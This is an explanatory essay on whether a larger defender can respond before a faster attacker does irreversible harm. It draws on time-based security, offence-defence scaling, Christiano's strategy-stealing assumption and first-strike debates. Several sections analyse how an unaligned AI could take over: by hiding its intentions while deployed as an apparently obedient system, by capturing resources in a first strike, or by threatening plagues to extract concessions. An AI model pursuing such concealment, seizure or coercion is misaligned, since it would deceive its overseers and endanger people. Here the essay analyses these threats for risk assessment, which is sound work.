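# Attack Speed and Response Speed: Does a Larger Defender Have Time to React?

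## The question and how to time an attack against a response

A defender with far more resources than its attacker can still lose if the attack is over before the defender can use them. Suppose one actor holds 1% of the world's computers, weapons, people and money, and attacks everybody else, who together hold the other 99%. At the moment of the attack, most of the 99% is not being used for defense. Factories are making cars, servers are running payrolls, and soldiers are asleep. Somebody has to notice the attack, get others to agree on a response, and redirect these resources before they are of any use. If that takes a week and the attack does irreversible damage in an hour, most of the 99% plays no part in the outcome.

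The attacker could be a state, a terrorist group or a company. In writing on AI risk it is often an "unaligned" AI system, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The timing problem is the same in each case.

### Some terms

A side's *resource share* is the fraction of all relevant resources that it controls. A country's wheat harvest, for example, is relevant in a long siege but not in an afternoon-long attack on its power grid.

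Resource share alone doesn't settle who wins, since attacking may be cheaper or dearer than defending. The *offence-defence balance* compares the two costs: how much must a defender spend to offset each unit that an attacker spends? Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote an example from Sean Lynn-Jones, who writes the ratio the other way up, with the attacker's spending first. If a state must spend $3 million on forces to beat a neighbour that has spent $1 million and stays on the defensive, his balance is 3:1. The defender then needs only about 33 cents to offset each of the attacker's dollars, and defence is the cheaper business. For the 1% to win on spending alone, the tilt would have to be enormous in the other direction, with the defenders needing more than $99 to offset each of the attacker's dollars. (Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the ratio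 can change as both sides spend more, so a figure that holds for small armies may not hold for large ones.)

A *first strike* is the attack that opens a conflict, and *first-strike advantage* is the gain in expected outcome from attacking first instead of being attacked first. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this from the offence-defence balance, and the distinction is useful for the 1% case. Even when defence costs a third as much as attack, the first-strike advantage can be large if the first strike destroys what the other side needed to defend itself.

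*Machine tempo* is a pace of conflict set by automated systems that is too fast for people to decide each step. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave the 80,000 Hours podcast the example of air and missile defence on US Navy ships. Several missiles may arrive from different directions with almost no time to respond, so the crew can switch on an automatic mode in which the system detects them and shoots them down by itself. Countries have had such systems since at least the 1980s. Scharre describes this as a very narrow domain today and expects it to widen over several decades. Computer security has less violent examples. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists several decisions that can't wait for a person, including slowing down a burst of logins with stolen passwords, diverting a flood of junk traffic, and quarantining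 a machine that is sending data out.

### The timing test

*Harm time* runs from the start of an attack to the point at which the loss can no longer be reversed. *Response time* starts at the same moment and has three parts: detection (noticing the attack), decision (settling what to do, and getting permission to do it) and action (doing it, until it takes effect). The defence is in time only if

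detection + decision + action < harm time.

The *response margin* is harm time minus response time, and the test is whether it is positive. If it is negative, even a perfect response comes too late, though a response that arrives in time may still fail. Size is not itself part of the test, so a larger share of resources helps only to the extent that it shortens one of the three steps or lengthens harm time.

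Walls and locks lengthen harm time, but they give the defender more time to respond only if the alarm is in front of them. If the attacker gets through a barrier before anyone notices, the barrier adds the same number of minutes to harm time and to detection time, so the margin doesn't change.

Computer security has a similar, older test. Winn Schwartau, a writer on information warfare, described what he called time-based security in *Time-based security explained* (1998), and his later slides, *Analogue Network Security*, date the original model to 1994. By his own account in Times Higher Education, he and a companion worked out the mathematics in Warsaw. His essay for *Cyber Defense Magazine* gives the formula as P > D + R, where P is how long a protective device holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react to it.

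Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop. The plate-glass window gives no protection against a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within about a second, and the robbers assume that the police need two minutes to respond. That leaves 121 seconds of what he calls exposure, and the owner has to work out how much a thief can carry off in that time. For a computer network, he allows 10 seconds to detect an intruder, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and 2 minutes to fix the problem, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He admits that he uses the 5-minute figure to avoid embarrassing his audiences, and he notes that notification alone has taken as long as 64 hours, about the length of a weekend.

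Harm time differs slightly from Schwartau's P because it runs until the loss is final, not just until the protection fails. The shop window fails at once, but the owner may still get the jewels back if the police stop the car at the next corner. Schwartau also counts the decision as part of the reaction, though he knew that it mattered. He tells administrators to get management's agreement in advance that under condition A they will take reaction B, and he has seen companies come to a virtual halt in the middle of an attack because they had no such procedure. The decision arguably deserves its own term. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), which tests language models as a way to speed up detection, remarks that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time. This is an observation, not a measurement, but if it is right, a defender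 who buys better sensors is spending money on the smaller part of the delay.

A defender can detect an attack immediately and still act too late. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) introduces its model of time-based security with a case from February 2014, when the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked his own aircraft and told ground control that he had done so. The aircraft landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning without a fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not fly before 8 on weekdays. Switzerland had an air force and faced one man, but its fighters were not available until almost two hours after he landed.

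### A worked example

In an invented example, an attack does irreversible harm after 60 minutes, and the defender needs 10 minutes to detect it, 30 to decide and 15 to act. The response time is 55 minutes, which leaves a margin of 5 minutes. If the attack runs twice as fast and the response time stays the same, the harm comes at 30 minutes and the margin is minus 25 minutes.

| Case (minutes) | Harm time | Detection | Decision | Action | Margin |
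|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 60 | 10 | 30 | 15 | +5 |
| Attack twice as fast | 30 | 10 | 30 | 15 | −25 |
| Twice as fast, instant detection | 30 | 0 | 30 | 15 | −15 |
| Twice as fast, decision made beforehand | 30 | 10 | 0 | 15 | +5 |

This defender can respond in time if it makes the decision beforehand, which restores exactly the margin that the faster attack took away. Perfect detection alone would not be enough. With other numbers, a different step would be the bottleneck, so the example doesn't show that decisions are always the problem. But whatever the numbers and however large the defender, doubling the attacker's speed halves the harm time, a loss of 30 minutes here.

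In practice nobody knows these numbers in advance. Schwartau set P to zero for networks precisely because he saw no way to measure how long a firewall would hold. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, handles the difficulty by treating harm time and detection time as random. Prevention is then a matter of probability: the chance that detection time plus the delay between detection and an effective remedy comes out shorter than harm time. If both times follow exponential distributions (the event is equally likely to happen in any given second, however long one has already waited), and the remedy takes a fixed time m, the chance of prevention is

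γ / (α + γ) × e^(−αm),

where α is the rate at which harm arrives and γ the rate of detection.

In the preprint's illustration, which uses made-up rates, harm arrives after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10. The defender prevents the harm 83% of the time if the remedy is instant, but only 46% of the time if the remedy takes 30 seconds. With the slower remedy, the defender is still 10 seconds early on average, yet it loses more often than it wins because many attacks finish well before the average one does. Instant detection would raise the 46% only to 55%. Real attacks need not follow the assumed distribution, but a defender whose typical margin is slightly positive should not assume it is safe. The same caution applies to the 5 minutes in the first row of the table.

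### Three things that people call speed

People call an attack fast when harm spreads quickly once it has begun. The worked example uses "fast" in this sense, which means a short harm time. When the harm comes from something that copies itself, such as a computer worm or a disease, the usual measure is *doubling time*, the time it takes for the number of infected machines or people to double.

They also call an attack fast when little warning precedes it, which is a separate matter. Schwartau recalls that in the Cold War the United States would have had some 18 to 22 minutes after a Soviet launch to launch its own missiles. A defender that receives a warning and believes it can finish detection and decision before the harm clock starts. In the worked example, 40 minutes' warning would cover both steps and leave only the 15 minutes of action, so the defender would have 15 minutes to spare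 even against the doubled attack. Conversely, an attack that takes days to do its damage may come with no warning.

The remaining sense of attack speed is how fast the attacker changes tactics. Scharre expects swarms of drones that adjust to the enemy in real time and coordinate faster and on a larger scale than people can. Running the timing test once is not enough against such an opponent. Suppose the whole campaign needs a week to do lasting harm, the defender needs 55 minutes to work out and carry out a response, and the attacker switches methods every 30 minutes. Each response then arrives 25 minutes after the attacker has dropped the method it was meant to stop, even though the margin against the whole campaign appears to be nearly a week. The defender needs either to respond faster or to find a response that works against many methods at once.

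None of the three senses covers a slow attack that nobody notices. Harm time may be long in such an attack, but detection uses up all of it. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware cases with an exact discovery time in a public database of security breaches reported up to 2016. Discovery took 198 days on average, and victims discovered only about a third of the attacks within 60 days. If thieves need a month to copy the data and the victim takes 198 days to notice, the margin is minus 168 days, even if the defender then decides and acts instantly. The database has very little on how long the theft itself takes. Only four cases give exact times for both theft and discovery, and in all four the thieves had taken the data before the victim noticed. Four cases from voluntary public reports are thin evidence, and the figures are now a decade old, but they fit the idea that an attack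 can succeed through stealth instead of speed.

A defender in that position can't wait for an alarm. Game theorists study this problem with a model called FlipIt, in which two players compete for control of an asset. Either can spend resources to seize it at any moment, but neither can see who holds it. In *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues connect the model to a practical remedy, auditing or resetting key systems even when nothing looks wrong. The interval between resets then replaces detection time in the inequality.

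### Three answers

There are three main views on whether the 99% can react in time.

One answer is that the larger side still wins, because it contains ninety-nine groups as large as the attacker, and each has some strategy that works about as well as the attacker's. This is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Paul Christiano (2019) set out for unaligned AI in an essay of the same name.

Another is that a fast first strike cancels the larger share, because it destroys or captures resources before their owners can use them.

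The third is that preparation decides the outcome before the attack begins, because patches, barriers and stockpiles already handed out (*standing defence*) work when the attack comes without anyone having to make a new decision.

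## The view that the larger side still wins

Christiano applies the 1% case to an unaligned AI, and hopes that humans, with the other 99% of resources, can expect to keep at least 99% of the influence over the long-run future. He has in mind a contest broader than a war, in which both sides gather money, land, computers and allies, and the outcome is how much each ends up with. His argument only requires that humans be able to do what the AI does, not that they be cleverer or quicker.

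### Ninety-nine groups as good as the attacker

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, every player picks an action and the players then divide a fixed prize, so their shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares.

Suppose the attacker is one player in a hundred. Each of the other 99 finds out how the attacker chooses its action, including any dice it rolls, and chooses its own in the same way, independently of the others. All hundred players are then in the same position, so each must expect 1% of the prize, and the 99 together expect 99%. This is the k = 100 case of Taylor's general result that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown facts about the world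 turn out to be.

The guarantee is weaker for narrower majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half of the prize. But at 99 to 1 the guarantee is strong, and it doesn't require the ninety-nine groups to trust each other or agree on a plan. Each needs only as much internal coordination as the attacker has, so humanity's history of disagreement is not an objection.

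The theorem assumes that the majority knows the attacker's policy and that everyone moves at the same time, so nobody gets a head start. Another difficulty, Taylor adds, is that the right way to gain resources in the real world depends on one's situation. If a company buys the mine next to its factory, a rival can't copy the move by buying the same mine, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent move would be.

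The strategy-stealing assumption extends the theorem to the real world. In Christiano's wording, the human group's strategy has to capture a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence that people can decide how to use later. He specifies flexible influence because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is most plausible for accumulating resources. If an unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned one can use the same method to make money for humans.

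Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build smart AIs without learning to align them. Building a very smart AI is then a good strategy only for someone who happens to want what the AI wants. Another is that the AI may care more about the future than people do. If an AI with 1% of the resources invests everything, and humans invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss and thinks the majority might recover part of it by taxing savers.

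Threats are harder to deal with. The 1% may threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the 99% can't copy this strategy because it wants the world intact. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this problem is. Overall, he thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to act on.

### Copying and stopping

At the end of the post, Christiano remarks that a large coalition of humans isn't limited to copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This is arguably a better reason to expect the larger side to win than the symmetry argument. Copying still leaves the attacker with its 1%, which might be enough to do irreversible harm, whereas stopping the attacker prevents that harm.

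Another of Taylor's theorems shows how much a majority can gain by acting together. Suppose everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. A majority whose members all name the same randomly chosen number always wins. An outsider has one chance in a thousand of naming that number, so the majority takes at least 99.9% of the prize on average, even if it has only 51% of the players. But its members must first agree on the number and keep it secret. Taylor doubts they could, because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

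Delay also affects copying and stopping differently. Suppose the 1% finds a way to double its resources every year while everybody else's stay the same. If the others copy the method a year late, the attacker has grown from 1 unit to 2, against their 99, and holds just under 2% of the total. The delay has reduced the majority's share by about one percentage point, and the shares then stay constant because everybody grows at the same rate.

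Copying the attacker works less well when the others start late. If the attacker doubles its resources every day and the others take a week to start copying, the attacker has 128 units to their 99 by then. The example also assumes that the attacker leaves the others alone while they catch up, which people who worry about first strikes would not accept. Still, the disadvantage grows gradually with delay, and copying late is better than not copying at all.

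Stopping an attack is different, because a response that comes a minute after the harm time prevents no more of the harm than one that comes a year after. Stopping an attack also usually requires several groups to pool their strength, which takes time, because a single group of the attacker's size is only an even match for it. So the majority's best option is the one that requires a positive response margin. The symmetry argument can't show that the majority has this margin, because nobody in Taylor's games has to react to anything.

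### Why more spending eventually favours the defender

In the symmetry argument, attack and defence are equally hard. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a reason to think that defence gets relatively easier as both sides spend more. They use a formula from economics, called a contest success function, that gives the attacker's expected success for any level of investment by each side. They then increase both investments in proportion and see whether the attacker does better or worse.

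One of their two main cases is the search for software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an intruder into a system. If the defender finds a flaw, it can fix it. If only the attacker finds it, the attacker has a "zero day", a way in that nobody has patched. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, and the two searches are independent. The expected number of zero days is

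A × (N − D) / N,

that is, the number of flaws the attacker finds times the fraction the defender has missed.

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical system with 10,000 flaws. In one column, the attacker puts as much effort into searching as the defender. In the other, it puts in 1/99 as much, as in the 1% case.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days, equal attacker | Zero days, attacker with 1/99 of the effort |
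|---|---|---|
| 990 | 892 | 9 |
| 4,950 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 8,910 | 971 | 10 |
| 9,900 | 99 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns rise and then fall. At first, the two sides find mostly different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more ways in. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws and has probably already fixed any that the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops at a gap in a thinly held front until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front without gaps.

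A defender with 99 times the attacker's effort cuts the number of zero days by a factor of 99 at every level of spending, but the number doesn't reach zero until the search is nearly complete. One opening may be enough for an attacker, and a defender that has found half the flaws in this system still leaves 25 for an attacker with a tiny fraction of its effort.

The outcome also depends on how much the two sides' searches overlap. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) imagines a superior defensive AI that deals with a million likely flaws and attack techniques, and an inferior offensive AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker has a possible way in if any of the thousand is missing from the million, but gets nothing if the defender's system finds everything the attacker's does. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise conclude that overlap favours the defender,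 and think highly optimised search tools may overlap more in what they find than human searchers do.

The pattern isn't universal. They argue that missile defence probably favours the attacker more and more as both sides build up. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through, which is 4 if the attacker fires 100 and 40 if it fires 1,000. The defender can't easily stop the rest by firing many more interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

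The model includes very little about timing. It leaves out first-strike advantage and has only one round, in which both sides apply all their investments. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that it therefore can't represent reinforcements arriving or a second wave of attackers. They suspect that adding rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they haven't explored this in depth.

In the software case, the model has only a single round, so it ignores the order of events. If the attacker finds a flaw on Monday and uses it on Tuesday, and the defender finds it on Friday, the formula still counts the flaw as covered. The formula also leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix on every machine. And D includes only the searching that the defender has actually done, so programmers who are busy with other work add nothing to it. The model gives a good reason to expect a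 large defender to win if it has already put its resources to work, but it doesn't show whether the defender could put them to work after the attack starts.

### Lohn's case for the cyber defender

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments from the literature that the cyber defender has an advantage and nine that the attacker does. He asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument, but did not try to decide which side comes out ahead.

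One of the nine arguments for the defender is that attacks take time. An intruder usually has to study the target, get in, gain higher privileges and move to other machines, often in sequence and sometimes repeating a stage. This helps explain why states plant their tools in other countries' infrastructure during peacetime. Lohn also reports a suggestion that Russia's cyberattacks during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine were limited because its hackers had too little time to prepare.

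AI could shrink this advantage even if it speeds up defence more than attack. An attacker that can mount an intrusion in days or weeks instead of months gives less warning. Cyberattacks that once took too long to prepare might become practical in a ground invasion lasting days. But speeding up most stages of an attack may not help much, because a single slow stage is enough to keep the whole campaign slow.

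Lohn argues more directly from size, pointing out that defenders outnumber attackers. Nearly everyone has a system to protect, and defenders share what they learn. When one discovers a new attack technique, antivirus updates can automatically spread that knowledge to the rest. Attackers who share their methods risk alerting defenders, who read the same forums and can download the same tools. Having so many defenders also creates a large market for security products, which funds research.

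The first victim to detect an attack can warn the others, and this is probably the clearest way in which numbers help a defender respond faster. It works only if the attacks come one after another, because if the attacker hits every target at the same time, there is nobody left to warn. Some flaws also stay open after a warning. Lohn gives the example of hardware flaws, which are hard to patch.

Lohn also discusses the claim that cyber conflict is fast in its single actions but slower at the level of campaigns. Network scans and permission changes are already so fast that AI is unlikely to speed them up much, but it can speed up slower technical work, such as finding flaws and writing patches. Campaigns often have to wait for people and bureaucracies to settle operational and strategic questions. He expects this to continue for as long as humans want to stay in control of the agents that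 work for them, although the delays would probably shrink as people delegate more.

That reasoning fits states better than it fits the attacker in Christiano's example. A general who wants to approve each step slows down his own attack, but an unaligned AI doesn't need a general's approval. One argument Lohn lists on the attacker's side is that defenders generally have more bureaucracy. They may need approval to wipe a machine or stop a program, and they have to keep their systems running while they respond. The 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed computers and grounded airlines, shows the damage a hasty fix can do. So if campaigns stay slow because people insist on making the decisions, that may mostly slow the defender.

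### The historical record

History offers another argument for the larger side. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but lone criminals with pocket computers have not brought down whole economies, though a person of that era might have expected them to. Cyberattacks are a constant nuisance, but no country has gained a decisive advantage from them. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a visible rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per head of population have fluctuated enormously since 1400, with little long-run trend, even as machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons arrived. On this view, anyone who expects the next technology to upset the balance has to explain why the earlier ones didn't.

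A possible explanation is that most attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore both helps and hurts them. This is plausible for rival states, but less so for an attacker that has little to protect or doesn't mind losing it.

The statistics are a poor measure of the offence-defence balance, because war deaths depend heavily on how much loss a population will bear before its government gives up. The First World War, when trenches and machine guns favoured the defence, was one of the deadliest periods in the series. Temporary swings also matter, because a return to the average after fifty years doesn't help the people who lived through the worst ten, and nobody would be left to record a swing large enough to end civilisation. Cheap genome sequencing is recent enough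 that the lack of attacks so far proves little.

Moreover, some technologies did shift the balance. During the Second World War, governments put teams of mathematicians to work on each other's codes, and it was uncertain who would succeed. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly, although spies can still steal the password or trick the user. Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, went further. It lets two strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key, something that many people had assumed was impossible. (A large enough quantum computer would break the versions in common use, but cryptographers have already designed replacements.)

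Measuring losses as a share of the online economy doesn't capture this change. People put valuable things online only once they can protect them reasonably well, so the share may stay modest whether the balance shifts toward attackers or defenders. Without public-key encryption, there would be far less online banking and shopping, so the internet would contain much less worth stealing and would look about as safe as it does now.

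The encryption case therefore counts against the claim that the balance never moves, though it moved in the defender's favour. It also made societies more exposed to any later shift towards the attacker, because more money came to move over computer networks. In 1970, somebody who could break every code would have found very little money to steal that way.

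## The view that a fast first strike cancels a larger share

Under the symmetry argument, each of the ninety-nine groups has a strategy as good as the attacker's, but a group has to survive long enough to use it. A commenter on Christiano's essay made this objection with a story about two duelling cowboys. The slow one plans to copy the fast one's strategy and expects a draw, but the fast one shoots him before his gun has left its holster. By the time the slow one works out that the strategy was to shoot first, he is dying and it is too late to copy it.

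Another reader objected that a slower gunman never had half of the power, so the story doesn't test an argument about equals. The commenter accepted this and made the two men equally fast. The change makes no difference, because the man who waits for his opponent to act still sees the move too late. Copying an opponent doesn't protect against him if he has a workable way to eliminate his rivals.

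The commenter received a fair reply that strategy-stealing only means that an equally good strategy exists, not that one side watches the other and imitates it. Christiano answered similarly elsewhere in the comments, explaining that an aligned AI would find its strategy by the same kind of search as the unaligned AI. In the duel, the slow man could have worked out for himself that shooting first is best. If both men work this out and draw at the same moment, each has an even chance, as the symmetry argument implies.

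But that requires both men to know they are in a duel and be willing to start it. The phrase "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about who goes first. In board games such as noughts and crosses, an extra piece never hurts. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could put a piece anywhere and then use the same method with a piece to spare, so both would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no sure win. The proof doesn't rule out a sure win for the first player, so it offers the second player no reassurance.

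The same difficulty appears with a hundred players. If every group plans to wipe out all the others and each is equally likely to strike first, the attacker wins one time in a hundred and the human groups together win the other ninety-nine. Taylor's guarantee holds, but in every one of those cases only one group survives. Few human groups would want to copy that strategy even if they thought of it in time.

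### How much a first strike has to take

The duel is also one against one, which makes a first strike look easier than it would be for the 1%. Suppose the fast gunman faces 99 men who each need three seconds to draw, and he fires once a second. He hits three at most, and the remaining 96 shoot back. To win, he needs a weapon that hits all of them at once, such as a bomb.

The important quantity is the *surviving reserve*, the part of the defender's resources that still works after a first strike. In the table, the attacker starts with 1 unit of resources and the defender with 99, and the strike uses up none of the attacker's resources.

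| Part of the majority's resources that the strike takes | Surviving reserve | Attacker's resources if the strike destroys them | Attacker's resources if the strike captures them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 1 | 90.1 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1 | 99.01 |

An attacker that destroys 90% of the majority's resources is still outnumbered almost ten to one, and it has to destroy about 99% to match what the majority has left. An attacker that can take over those resources needs to capture only half, because each hijacked computer is subtracted from the majority's total and added to the attacker's.

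The first-strike view is much easier to defend for attacks that capture resources than for attacks that destroy them. An attack that kills people but leaves their factories standing could be either, depending on whether the attacker can run the factories afterwards. A terrorist group couldn't, but an AI with enough robots perhaps could.

The table overstates the defender's remaining strength if the strike has killed the people who know how to use a surviving tank or data centre, or cut the communications between them, because it still counts that tank or data centre as working. On the other hand, it assumes that the whole strike lands before anybody responds. If the strike comes in stages, the majority needs a positive response margin only against the later stages, as long as enough of its resources survive the earlier ones.

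### An attacker that nobody recognises

The majority could also strike first and destroy the attacker before it is ready. With 99 times the resources, it would probably succeed. The commenter replies that the majority would have to know it has an opponent, and that a sensible attacker would begin by hiding. The majority then can't strike first or decide in advance how to respond to this particular opponent. Even after the attack, the survivors may need time to work out whom to fight.

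An actor with 1% of the world's resources might not be able to hide. The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so 1% is over $1 trillion, roughly the output of the Netherlands, and somebody would notice an actor that large. Hiding intentions is easier. If thousands of companies run an AI system every day and it appears to do what they ask, everyone knows that the system exists, but nobody counts it as an opponent. Until the attack, the computers it runs on would even be counted among the majority's resources. This seems the more plausible version of the hidden-attacker argument, and it also fits an attack that captures resources.

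A smaller attacker can hide more easily but has less to strike with, so it matters how small an attacker could be and still win. The commenter claims that a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of victory today because current technology heavily favours offence, but does not explain how they arrived at that number. The group could win on spending alone only if offsetting each of its dollars cost the defenders more than $399. Measured by world output, 0.25% is over $250 billion a year, more than any country except the United States and China spends on its armed forces. Governments with far more than 0.25% of the world's resources have existed for a long time, and none has eliminated everyone else. That is weak evidence against the claim, because none of them had much reason to try, and any that attacked a nuclear power would have been destroyed too.

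The 0.25% figure could be right, but for now it is a guess. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), gives a reason to be wary of such numbers in either direction. He notes that experts still dispute offence-defence theory after decades of scholarship, and he thinks people's quick intuitions about the balance between an unaligned AI and humanity are probably imprecise in many hidden ways.

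The commenter concludes from these premises that the hidden attacker should end up with everything, unless the secret gets out or the offence-defence balance is very different from what the commenter supposes. This follows if the attacker has a single blow that nobody can block. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a blow exists, and the cowboy story is not evidence either way.

### Fragility and recklessness

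Another reader replied that Christiano had already addressed the objection in his list of eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The reader pointed to the items on human fragility and recklessness, and the one on people caring about things other than the long-run future.

Humans are fragile, and an AI working for them has to keep them alive. People want to live, and they also need time to find out what they want and tell their AIs. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have to protect anyone, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. The humans' AI can't make the same threat, because a plague doesn't hurt a paperclip-maker. Christiano adds that machines may instead be the more vulnerable side, since they rely on complicated infrastructure that might turn out to be even more fragile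 than people. He also mentions the extreme defence of putting some humans into cold storage and reviving them later. He thinks this would work, but that most people would hate it and that it will almost certainly not be necessary.

Recklessness is a difference in what the two sides are prepared to risk. Someone who doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous methods that a more careful rival has to avoid. Christiano is thinking of technologies that carry some risk of extinction. He doesn't consider this a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, pointed out that some people might do it on purpose, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage and that this might deserve its own item.

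A similar asymmetry makes it possible for the 1% to demand half of everything by threatening to destroy the world. How far the threat works depends partly on timing. If the majority gives in, it keeps 50 units. If it refuses, it keeps 99 units or, if the 1% goes through with the threat and succeeds, nothing. A majority that cares only about its average share should refuse as long as it puts the chance of destruction below about 49%. Suppose the 1% is certain to try, but the majority could stop six attempts out of ten. Refusing is then worth 59.4 units on average, against 50 for giving in. A majority that can't stop any attempt would have to give in to the same threat. (A majority that hates the idea of extinction more than this arithmetic allows for would give in sooner.)

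Fragility and recklessness explain why the majority can't copy certain strategies even with plenty of time, but they don't fully account for the duel. The two cowboys are equally fragile and neither wants to die, yet the one who shoots first still wins. The commenter who told the story complained that an essay that opens by hoping for 99% of the future should say straight away that the 1% might simply kill the 99%. That is partly a complaint about emphasis, but the essay's items also mainly address what each side wants and can bear to lose, rather than who moves first, which decides the duel.

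Speed and reluctance can be hard to separate. In another forum discussion of AI and the offence-defence balance, one participant worried that the worst actor would be the first to put all of its resources into exponential growth. More decent people with equally good AI would hesitate to turn the moon, let alone the earth, into a military-industrial plant, or to overturn the world's political order. They would fall behind because they didn't want to start, even if they could have moved just as fast. Others replied that exponential growth helps defenders as much as attackers, and that everyone else would probably have advanced AI too, and far more resources. This reply is convincing if the others start soon after they see what is happening. But if resources double every day, a week of hesitation would put them as far behind as a week of slow copying.

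### A game about risking ruin

Wei Dai later built a small game to show how strategy-stealing can fail even when both players calculate perfectly. The game has two players, A and B, and at most one can win.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

At time 1, A has a button. If A presses it, the game ends, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also pass, or surrender and let B win. If A passes, B gets the button at time 2 and has the same options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both players pass, each has a 50% chance of winning at time 3.

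To solve the game, start at the end. At time 2, B gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average by pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by passing and 0 by surrendering, so B presses. A can foresee this at time 1 and compares:

- pressing: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- passing, after which B presses and wins 60% of the time: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrendering: 2

A surrenders, and B gets its full 3 without pressing the button. A would have preferred that both players pass, which would give A 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5, but B has no reason to pass.

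A had the same button as B, with the same odds, and had it earlier. It still couldn't use B's strategy, because only A prefers its opponent's win to ruin for both. A gets 2 if B wins and 0 if both lose, while B gets 0 whether A wins or both lose. The symmetry argument doesn't apply because it assumes that the players divide a fixed prize. Here the payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose.

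Whether A surrenders depends on how bad losing would be for A. If a win for B were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press the button instead. The game is therefore of limited use for understanding an attacker that intends to kill everyone. For the victims of such an attacker, defeat is worth about 0, the same as ruin, so they have no reason to surrender. The game fits rivals who could live under each other's rule, such as two countries racing to develop a technology, and Wei Dai mentions technological races as an example of contests that aren't zero-sum.

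The game is even weaker evidence that speed wins, because the player who moves first surrenders. Two variations of the game show what difference moving first makes.

In one variation, a win for B is worth 0 to A, and everything else stays the same. A then presses the button at time 1 and gets 1.8 on average, while B gets nothing. If B had the button first, the payoffs would be reversed. This variation is the same as the duel, and moving first is worth a great deal to either player.

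In the other, the payoffs are the original ones but B gets the button first. If B passes, A will pass too, because passing gives it 2.5, while pressing gives it 1.8 and surrendering gives it 2. B would then get only 1.5, so it presses at once. On average, B gets 1.8 and A gets 1.2, with a 40% chance that both lose. Both players do worse than in the original game, in which B got 3 and A got 2.

B therefore does best when A has time to see the danger and give in. A reckless player that strikes before anyone can surrender has to take a risk that it could have only threatened to take. If so, an attacker that wants concessions may prefer to leave the defender time to decide, while an attacker that wants the defender dead has no reason to.

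### Whether the contest is zero-sum

In a zero-sum contest, such as dividing a fixed prize, whatever one side gains the other loses. Wei Dai's objection matters only if real conflicts are far from zero-sum. One reply was that most conflicts are close to zero-sum once people have more or less completely solved alignment. For someone who cares chiefly about the very long run, the prize is then the resources of the universe, and their quantity is nearly fixed. The respondent allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, and added that even a majority with aligned AI might have to defend itself in unpleasant ways, such as living in sealed bunkers and limiting its exposure to dangerous ideas.

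Wei Dai answered that war can destroy much of the prize. Even if no war happens, the possibility gives an advantage to whoever is readier to risk one. A race to colonise space might also use up a lot of what the racers are competing for. In Wei Dai's example, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of it on competing for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A ends up with

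(0.5 − *a*) + *a* / (*a* + *b*).

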